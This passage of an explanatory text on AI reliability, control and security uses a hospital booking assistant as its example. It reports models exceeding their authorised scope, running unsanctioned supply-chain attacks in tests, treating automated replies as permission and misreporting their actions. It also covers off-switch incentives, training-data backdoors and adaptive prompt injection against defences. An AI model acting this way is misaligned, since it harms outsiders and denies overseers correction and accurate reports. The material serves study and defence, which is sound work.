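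On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) puts its 80% horizon at only 3 hours 6 minutes, a second-hand figure that it credits to the business professor Ethan Mollick. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% therefore means limiting the model to tasks at most a fifth as long.

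Both ends of that gap are uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and METR (2026) reported in January that only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. In March, before Mythos Preview joined the chart, METR (2026) estimated very roughly that correcting errors in the human times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by 30% and raise their 80% horizons by 20%. The same correction would shrink the ratio between Mythos Preview's two horizons from about five to about three.

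Whether an agent succeeds on a long task depends partly on the task, not only on chance. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, the model would have succeeded on all six attempts at only about one task in 64. This is fairly good news for a hospital, because it can learn which kinds of letter not to give the assistant.

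Even an 80% success rate is far too low for booking cancer patients. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the success rate follows an S-curve in the logarithm of task length, passing through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3.1 hours, it would reach 99% at about four minutes. That figure is only an extrapolation, far outside the range in which anyone has checked the curve.

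These horizons have been growing quickly. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and the median expert in its survey expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview nearly reached 3.4 hours within weeks. METR's newer results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

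### Where failures enter during the life cycle

Some failures have little to do with chance, because a decision at an earlier stage has built them in.

**Design.** The supplier may give the assistant the wrong objective, such as maximizing the share of letters booked without a clerk's help. Training on that score will discourage the assistant from passing doubtful letters to a clerk, and a test that uses the same score won't reveal the problem. The 2021 ISO/IEC report distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use. A badly specified objective can pass verification. Consultants could catch it by judging a sample of finished bookings without knowing the score.

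**Data collection.** An overall error rate can hide poor results on eye-clinic letters caused by having few of them in the training set. If eye clinics send 2% of the letters and the assistant gets 40% of those wrong, these errors add only 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate. For each clinic, the supplier can compare its share of the training set with its share of the hospital's post, and report a separate error rate.

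A test set may differ from real use. It may contain only letters from practices that also supplied the training data, or too few of the letters that matter most. If 30 of 1,000 test letters concern suspected tumours and the assistant gets all 30 right, its true error rate on such letters could still be almost 10% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

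The commentator Ramez Naam sees a similar mismatch in METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that tasks that can be marked automatically are tidier than real work. Using OpenAI's data on its internal use, he finds that the 80% horizon there grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. The hospital could check for this mismatch with a field trial in which, for a few weeks, the assistant only proposes bookings and clerks make the real ones.

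**Deployment.** The assistant now depends on a live calendar that may time out or return an error. Engineers can trigger such faults in advance. Rabanser and colleagues injected them with a probability of 20%, and most models handled them well, along with renamed fields and changed date formats. Somewhat surprisingly, the same models could have trouble with a reworded instruction.

**Operation.** Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data it was trained on. Drift is a shift that develops over time. Shifts take two forms, which need different checks. When practices adopt a new template, the letters change but the right booking for each patient does not. Software can detect this by comparing this week's letters with last year's. When a new medical guideline makes a symptom urgent, the letters look the same but the right booking for patients with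 that symptom changes. Statistics about the letters won't show this, so clerks or doctors have to check a fresh sample of bookings regularly.

**Updating.** A new version can break something that used to work, which engineers call a regression. In a case from the ISO/IEC outline, a system always uses the latest version of a commercial language model. The newer versions are better overall, but some have produced output in a format that the rest of the system can't process. The supplier can stay on a fixed version until the new one has passed the old tests. It should compare results letter by letter, because a better average can hide new mistakes. For example, a version that fixes 17 letters and spoils 12 others still gains five in total. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies this idea to repeated runs, with a paired statistical test on the number of successes per task.

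**Retirement.** When the hospital switches off the assistant, another program, such as a reminder service that reads its bookings, may still depend on it. An up-to-date list of connected programs helps prevent this.

### Whether a robust system is also safe

An assistant that copes with every template, outage and rewording can still be unsafe. Robustness means that performance holds up, and whoever designs the test decides what counts as performance. The assistant that learned never to involve a clerk may avoid clerks in any language and with any template. By the supplier's score it is highly robust, but it will regularly book doubtful tumour cases wrongly. Averaging the loss L in the formula above over more conditions doesn't help, because L measures the wrong thing.

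Namiot and Ilyushin also point out, in *On the robustness and security of Artificial Intelligence systems*, that the classical definition of robustness requires small changes to the input to leave the result unchanged, but does not require the result to be correct. A program that gives every patient a routine appointment satisfies this definition. Sometimes a small change should alter the result, as when a doctor replaces "routine" with "urgent". The 2023 ISO/IEC standard therefore lists sensitivity, the extent to which outputs vary when inputs change, alongside stability.

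Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue goals its user doesn't share. They keep their safety measure out of the combined reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a high average.

The claim is partly right. If the loss reflects actual harm to patients and the stated conditions match the hospital's, a low average loss does mean little harm on average. Robustness also helps a system with the right objective, because without it the system would fail whenever a template changed. With the wrong objective, robustness can make matters worse, because the assistant keeps working where a fragile one would break down visibly and a clerk would step in.

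Safety doesn't always require reliability, either. An assistant that gives up on half of all letters and hands them to a clerk is unreliable by any of the definitions above, but it may harm nobody, as long as a clerk is there and the assistant actually stops.

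## Controllability: directing, correcting and stopping a system

An assistant that gives up on half its letters is harmless only if it actually stops. Controllability includes stopping the assistant in time, as well as directing and correcting it. The hospital directs its assistant by listing the clinics it may book, corrects it by telling it mid-job that one of them has closed, and stops it by halting all bookings.

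A reliable system can be hard to control. Suppose one assistant books appointments correctly from 999 of every 1,000 letters but has no pause button. If it starts booking appointments at a closed clinic, nobody can stop it. A second assistant gets one letter in ten wrong but holds every booking until a clerk confirms it. The second assistant is much less reliable but easy to stop, and it is probably safer if the clerks read what they confirm.

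Oversight also differs from control, because a person can watch a system without being able to intervene. The clerk who saw the runaway bookings had oversight but no control, and a legal duty to oversee the assistant would not have helped her. Some developers try to combine the two. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI set up monitors that evaluate the model's written reasoning and trigger a security response meant to review and interrupt risky activity.

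### What engineers mean by control

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification published in April 2024, defines controllability as the property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system" (ISO/IEC, 2024). The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, so a separate program that halts the assistant after twenty bookings in a minute would qualify.

ISO/IEC requires a controllable system to show its state to the controller and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The night clerk could see the bookings pile up but could not give the assistant an instruction. The supplier's engineers, who could pause it, were at home and could not see that it needed pausing. ISO/IEC calls a system out of control when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. The causes may include a lost connection, a shortage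 of resources or a security problem, since attackers can also target the stop channel.

Stopping a system can do harm if it leaves a task half done. If the assistant is moving a hundred appointments and a clerk halts it after it cancels an old slot but before it books the new one, the patient has no appointment. ISO/IEC's vocabulary includes the term "atomic operation" for an operation that a system performs either completely or not at all. If each move is atomic, the clerk can stop the job at any point without leaving any patient unbooked.

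Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and industrial processes, uses "controllable" in a different sense. A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs can bring it to any desired state in finite time. Take a cart with position x and speed v, which an operator pushes with force u at each step t:

x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t  
v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t

The operator can move the cart from rest at 0 to rest at 10 in two steps by pushing with force 10 and then with force −10. Two suitable pushes can also bring it to any other position and speed, so the cart is controllable.

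The operator can learn little about a real cart from the proof. If the motor can't push harder than 1, the same trip takes at least seven steps, and the cart may hit a wall first. The operator also needs to know the equations, and nobody has equations of this kind for a language model with a calendar and a messaging service. Some sentence may well make the runaway assistant cancel all its bookings in the right order, but the clerk would have to find it by trial and error while new bookings came in. No input to the assistant can make a patient forget a message she has already read.

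In another respect, control theory's definition of controllability is stricter than the hospital needs, because it requires being able to bring the system to every possible state. The clerk only needs a quick way to bring the assistant from any state to one safe state, such as "paused, with nothing half-finished".

### Stopping a system in time

Neither of ISO/IEC's two conditions contains a deadline, although the specification counts time among the costs of control. The deadline can be written as

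T_detect + T_decide + T_execute < T_harm

where T_harm is the time from the first wrong action to the first harm that nobody can undo. People have to notice the problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision before then.

If an agent that makes bookings for a hospital acts every two seconds, it will take 150 actions during a five-minute review, before the reviewers decide whether to stop it. They could instead require approval before every action, but at thirty seconds each, 150 approvals would take 75 minutes, and the hospital would gain little over having clerks make the bookings.

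Lengthening T_harm is often easier. Suppose the assistant makes bookings at once, but every message to a patient stays in an outbox for ten minutes. The clerk notices the closed clinic after three minutes, takes two more to decide, and presses pause. She has 150 bookings to cancel, but no patient has received a message.

OpenAI takes a similar approach in its advice to developers on GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested prompts tell the model to continue working under reasonable, reversible assumptions and to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. Unlike the outbox, which delays messages whatever the model does, a prompt works only if the model follows it.

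Two incidents in 2026 show that the delay can arise at different points. On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Detection was fairly quick, and most of the delay came from deciding to stop the run and carrying out that decision. An agent that acted every two seconds would have taken about 4,500 further actions in that time.

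In July, the same month that OpenAI agents attacked the platform Hugging Face, AI agents also acted without permission at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a test of cyber skills. The technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, dates the unsanctioned activity from 25 to 28 July and counts 19 cases in 122 attempts. The agents did not succeed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. A faster way to stop them would have helped little, because nobody noticed the activity for up to three days.

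### Machines that accept correction

The timing condition assumes that the system does not resist being stopped. A machine that pursues a goal has some reason to resist, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a machine would do better by leaving its off switch enabled.

The game has two players, a robot R and a human H. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U, and it moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, it can switch itself off, or it can announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants what is best for the human but is uncertain about U. If the human knows U and permits only actions with a positive value, the robot's three options are worth

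- E[U] for acting at once,
- 0 for switching itself off,
- E[max(U, 0)] for waiting,

where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might also be bad. Such a robot has a positive reason to leave the switch in working order, because the human's decision carries information that it lacks.

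The figures are invented. A good action is worth 10 and a bad one −20. The last column assumes a human who makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the robot is 80% confident that its action is good, it should wait for any human who is right more than two thirds of the time. At 99% confidence, it should wait only for someone who is right more than 98% of the time; otherwise, it does better by bypassing her.

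Critics call the main objection to the theory the problem of fully updated deference. The robot has a reason to wait only while it can still learn something from the human. A useful robot learns quickly what people want, and the more it learns, the less reason it has to leave the switch alone.

A robot's decision about whether to accept shutdown can depend on how sure it is of what people want, and it may be sure and wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the idea that a robot which knew exactly what people want would need no off switch. But if its designers left the true human preference off the list of possibilities, more evidence will only make the robot confident in a wrong one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a 2018 paper by Ryan Carey, raises this kind of difficulty: a programmer's error in describing the possible goals can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown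 command. This seems a serious gap, because people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the designers have made a mistake.

Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original paper's assumptions about beliefs and human error typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any pattern of either, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers players who see different things. For example, a clerk who hasn't heard that a consultant is ill might halt a sensible reshuffle of appointments, and a robot that expects this has a reason not to wait for her.

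Developers do not build today's language models to explicitly calculate E[U], so the game is more useful for understanding incentives than for predicting how a particular model will behave, which requires testing.

### Models that exceed their assigned scope

When OpenAI described its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, it distinguished between severe cyber harm that malicious users could cause with the model and severe cyber harm that the model could cause through its own unauthorised actions. A model that goes beyond its assigned task without any attacker involved has an internal security problem, and there was a good deal of evidence of such behaviour in 2026.

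On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests it sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, which makes it harder for people to notice and correct its actions.

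The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. This is probably because a missing permission looks much like any other obstacle. If training rewards an agent for getting past error messages and dead links, it may get past restrictions too. Persistence makes an agent more reliable but can make it harder to control, so the two components of internal security can conflict. The press accounts give no failure rates, so it is unclear how large the problem was.

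AISI did publish rates for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before release. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios with the help of a language model and ran each five times, for up to 200 turns per run. In each scenario, the model had to solve a hard cybersecurity exercise with a defined target, after earlier attempts had failed and with internet access apparently left open by accident. Another language model simulated all the computers and people, so nothing reached a real network. AISI also switched off the filters OpenAI normally uses to block such activity.

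A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the target gets from someone else. In this case, that meant tampering with open-source projects outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for the older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios.

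These rates don't carry over to ordinary use, where the filters are on and few tasks resemble the exercise. They may be too low even for the test, since some runs ran out of turns before an attack was complete. But Souly and colleagues think some of the bad behaviour may have occurred because the model noticed signs of a simulation, and they call this the main limitation.

Unclear instructions also explain some of the unsanctioned actions. In the ten scenarios where the model had most often overstepped in early testing, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. AISI then added one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the number fell to 4 of 49, which is still about 8%.

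In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, while the two older models never did. The test software answered every question with the same automatic message, which told the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs the model treated this as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. Asking for permission is a safeguard only if the request can be refused, and many companies run agents with automatic replies like this one.

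OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order to AISI's. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Both results can be correct, because a model may stay within limits in one kind of task and exceed them in another. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September to acknowledge that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

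OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By then it had cut off its most capable systems' internet access and resumed training them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend. The new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes a good result harder to trust.

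AISI has also studied whether a correction works once a model has gone wrong. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the most serious case from July, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people outside the exercise. They started the simulation just before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work from which the model continued. With 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

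So the explicit correction worked most of the time, but with only 25 samples, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an instruction would often come from the user or the developer rather than from a summary, and a model might then give it more weight.

Giving the models more information was a poor substitute for instructing them. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often continued an attack in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. A model can therefore answer an operator's test questions correctly and still fail to act on those answers during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues want test environments that prevent a model from acting outside its scope even if it tries.

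## Resisting deliberate attempts to change how a system behaves

Mythos 5 attacked outsiders although nobody had asked it to. AI systems also have to withstand people who choose inputs to make them misbehave.

### The worst case instead of the average

Average-case robustness weights each condition, such as a letter template, by its share of real use. Adversarial robustness is the expected loss when an attacker makes the most damaging change that the threat model permits:

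E_{(x, y) ~ P} [ max_{x' ∈ A(x)} L(f(x'), y) ]

P describes the letters that arrive. A(x) is the set of versions of letter x that the attacker can produce, including x itself, and "max" picks the version with the highest loss.

| Term | Average over ordinary conditions | Most damaging permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| System f and loss L | The assistant and the cost of a wrong booking | The same |
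| Correct answer y | The right booking for the letter | The same, since the change must not alter what the patient needs |
| Source of variation | Conditions c, which nobody picks to cause trouble | Altered letters x', which the attacker picks from A(x) |
| Weight of each variation | Its share of real use, given by D | All the weight goes to the worst one |

Suppose letters arrive in 1,000 equally common layouts, and the assistant always misreads one of those layouts. It misreads 0.1% of letters on average, but an attacker who can choose the layout can make it misread every letter.

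The result depends on what A(x) contains. For images, researchers often limit how far each pixel may change. Letters have no such simple limit, because a clerk can't see a line added in white type but the model still reads it. Testers also can't search all possible changes to a letter, so they can report only the worst change they have found, and a worse one may exist.

Suppose one ordinary request in a million contains a phrase that makes a system fail. Ten million ordinary requests then cause ten failures, but an attacker who knows the phrase can cause a failure with every request. If the public starts to use the phrase half as often, ordinary failures drop to five, and the attack still works every time. The failure rate in normal use therefore measures how often people trigger the failure by accident, and is not a measure of security because it doesn't show how hard the trigger is to find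 or how much damage someone can do with it.

An attacker who doesn't know the phrase could send random ordinary requests, but would need about 700,000 of them for an even chance of causing one failure. A search guided by the system's answers is much quicker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. It also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. So if training makes the behaviour rarer without removing it, such a prompt still exists, though it may be hard to find.

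Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for hidden instructions aimed at coding agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so some targets were probably much harder than others. Even so, a hospital that receives letters from the same attacker every day would badly underestimate its risk if it relied on the 4.7% figure alone.

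### Two ways to sort attacks

In a taxonomy written for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by type of AI system, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The main goals are to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. For generative AI, which produces text or images, they add misuse, which means getting round the developer's restrictions. They leave out flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, so the taxonomy falls entirely under external security.

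Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, find the NIST scheme thorough but repetitive. Model poisoning, for example, appears under three separate numbers because it can serve several goals. They sort attacks by mechanism instead and arrive at eleven types:

- model extraction, the gathering of information about training data, and prompt stealing, which all aim at secrets;
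- data poisoning and model poisoning, which corrupt what the model learns or the model itself;
- evasion (altered inputs) and prompt injection;
- sponge attacks, which waste computing power;
- code injection, which hides malicious code in a model that others download;
- fine-tuning attacks, which use further training to remove safeguards or extract data;
- Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in a computer's memory chips.

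The guide also lists the possible effects of each type, so a hospital that fears a leak of its records can look up the attacks that might cause one. The NIST scheme is more useful for working out who might attack and why. Neither covers ordinary hacking, such as logging in with a stolen password, which falls under conventional cybersecurity.

Attacks on availability often need little access. In a sponge attack, for example, the attacker may only need to submit inputs that make the model do as much computing as possible. A hidden instruction can have a similar effect by telling the model to carry out a long task before it answers. The hospital can limit the damage by capping the time and output length for each letter.

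Three attacks on integrity show how much the necessary access varies.

| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do | Life-cycle stage | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Submit an input; a copy of the model or many queries make the attack easier | Operation | Faint specks on a scan make the software misread a date |
| Poisoned training data | Get examples into the training set | Data collection or training, with the damage in operation | False letters enter the archive from which the model learns |
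| Hidden instruction | Write something that the system will read | Operation | A letter contains a line in white type |

### Altered inputs

An attacker can make a model give a different answer by changing its input too slightly for a person to notice. Suppose a simple image classifier adds up evidence from 10,000 pixels, and a tiny change to any one pixel moves the total by 0.001 in either direction. Random noise pushes the total up at some pixels and down at others, so the total typically moves by about 0.1. An attacker who knows the weights can choose equally small changes that all push the total in the harmful direction, moving it by 10.

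Attackers without the weights have to approximate this through queries or a substitute model. Some attacks work on physical objects. Vassilev and colleagues describe stickers that make a classifier misread road signs, and printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition.

Real attackers often use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Researchers also examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages could not classify with confidence. They identified 100 as deliberate evasion, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating the most effective change. A defence that stops only mathematically optimised attacks would miss these.

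Vassilev and colleagues consider three classes of defence to have held up:

- **Adversarial training.** Developers generate attacks during training and teach the model the correct answers. This takes a lot of computing and usually costs some accuracy on ordinary inputs.
- **Randomised smoothing.** The system classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Developers can then prove that changes below a certain size won't alter the answer, but only for some inputs.
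- **Formal verification.** A program proves mathematically that a network's answer holds for a whole range of inputs. The method is expensive and scales poorly to large networks.

Proofs of this kind would help protect the hospital against specks on a scan, but they would not cover an added sentence, which is a much larger change.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons the training data changes what the model learns. The most troublesome result is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

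Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone, including an attacker, can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to plant a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which becomes an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption.

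The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing the beginning of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

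Inserting 250 poisoned documents was enough to create the backdoor in every size of model tested, but 100 was not. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the text, as was previously assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. There the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

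Diluting poisoned documents in a bigger training set therefore gives little protection. But the study does not show that 250 web pages could sabotage a commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and the team did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually weakened with further training on clean text. The largest model tested was also small compared with today's leading ones.

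Developers can restrict who supplies data and remove examples that look unusual. They can also train several models on separate parts of the data and combine their outputs by vote, or search a finished model for triggers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, cleaning the data works better when poisoned examples make up a large share of it. An attack that uses 250 documents poisons only a small share. Most methods for finding backdoors assume a fixed trigger and were built for image classifiers.

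Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have an advantage over poisoners because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

### Hidden instructions

Attackers can hide instructions in a letter, an email or a web page that an AI assistant reads. The defence is already running when they write these instructions, and the victim is often the system's legitimate user. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that could tell an assistant to send copies of that email to everyone in the user's address book.

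Narisetty and colleagues compare such attacks, which exploit the mixing of instructions with data, to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for, say, a name. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the command's structure before inserting the user's text, so the database never treats the text as a command. This works because database commands follow a strict grammar. Developers train models to follow instructions in ordinary language, which has no such grammar.

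Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, divide the defences into three families. Filters screen outside text and remove or flag anything that looks like an instruction. Prompt-level defences mark which text comes from outside, repeat the user's request after it, or train the model to give some messages priority over others. System-level defences mostly restrict what the agent may do, whatever the text says. (Ma and colleagues also include training a model to ignore instructions in data, although this still relies on the model.)

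### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have mostly tested these defences on fixed collections of known attacks. A filter can score well on such a test by learning to spot the usual phrases, which an attacker can then avoid.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). The original tests of these defences had mostly found attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tailored their methods to each defence and used a lot of computing power. Their programs proposed attacks, scored the results and improved the most promising candidates, while more than 500 people looked for attacks in a separate competition. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

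These rates don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, since the researchers deliberately put no tight limit on the attackers' effort. Ma and colleagues tested a much more limited attacker, which didn't know which defence was in place and learned only whether an attack had worked. It used a language model to study earlier attempts, guess the kind of defence, and rewrite the hidden text. They tested ten defences with five models, on tasks such as banking, travel and shopping. Most defences either were insecure or made the agent considerably less useful.

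In the same tests, vague requests made attacks more likely to succeed. An agent told to do whatever a letter asks has no way to recognise an unwanted request, while one told to book a named patient at a named clinic on Monday has little reason to do anything else.

Progent, a program that checks each of the agent's tool calls against a set of rules, was one of the defences that held up. Narisetty and colleagues tested it separately. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in each study.

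| Study | Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Marking trusted text, or repeating the user's request | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Ma and colleagues | PIGuard, a filter, on an agent using GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28.0% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Progent, on an agent using Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Without Progent, the fixed attacks in the last row succeeded 25.8% of the time. The adaptive attack, a single hand-written template, was probably weaker than the fixed ones, since Progent is unlikely to cope better with attackers who know about it. Narisetty and colleagues call their result one small data point on a weak model, and they did not try an attack optimised with access to the model's weights. The finding by Ma and colleagues is somewhat stronger evidence for Progent, because their attacker improved its text over several rounds. Neither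 result shows that such rules would withstand the effort that broke the 12 earlier defences.

### Safeguards that hold when the model is fooled

Once a model obeys a hidden instruction, the safeguards inside it (training and carefully worded prompts) have failed, but some of the safeguards around it (permissions, isolation, filters and logs) still work.

| Safeguard | In the hospital | Once the model obeys the hidden line |
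|---|---|---|
| Training and prompts | The model has learned to treat letters as data | Failed |
| Filtering by another model | A second model screens letters and outgoing messages | May hold, unless the attacker fools it too |
| Filtering by a fixed rule | Software blocks messages with more than one patient's name | Holds for what the rule covers |
| Permissions | The assistant can write only to addresses in the patient register | Holds, but the model can misuse the access it has |
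| Isolation | A model without tools reads the letter and passes on only name, complaint and urgency | Holds against the theft of the appointment list, but false entries get through |
| Logging | A separate server records every action | Prevents nothing, but helps staff notice and undo the damage |

None of the safeguards that hold relies on a language model to decide whether to apply it. If a program checks an address against a register, a persuasive message can't change the result. Narisetty and colleagues trace this idea to the "reference monitor" of 1970s computer security, a tamper-proof checkpoint that examines every action and is small enough to verify. They combine it with another old rule, under which a program that has read untrusted data can no longer authorise sensitive actions. For example, the hospital's assistant could read an outside letter and propose a booking, but it would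 then need a clerk's approval to send a patient's records anywhere.

Such restrictions also make a system less useful. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that untrusted data should not influence. An agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without it. No injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

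The rules can also fail. If a clerk copies a paragraph from an attacker's letter into her own request, the software will treat it as her words. Progent can use a language model to write its rules, which gives an attacker another model to fool. Rules about actions also don't stop a doctor from believing a false summary.

Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume an attacker can fool the model and plan the rest of the system accordingly. The hospital would then ask what the assistant could do with its current permissions if a stranger controlled it. The assistant could not send out the appointment list if the software allowed messages only to registered patients. It could still give an urgent slot to someone who doesn't need one, because booking urgent slots is its job. Doctors have to check a sample of bookings to catch this, as they already would for honest mistakes.

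## Keeping models, data and technical information confidential

A doctor who checks a sample of the assistant's bookings will not notice that someone has copied the patient records, because copying leaves the originals unchanged. If a contractor downloads two years of referral letters, the assistant will still book every patient as correctly as before, and every test of reliability and robustness will give the same result. The hospital may not learn of the theft until the letters are offered for sale.

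It can't undo the loss either. Staff can cancel a wrong booking or change a stolen password, but they can't change a diagnosis that strangers have read.

### What has to stay secret, and from whom

| Secret | Who should not have it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
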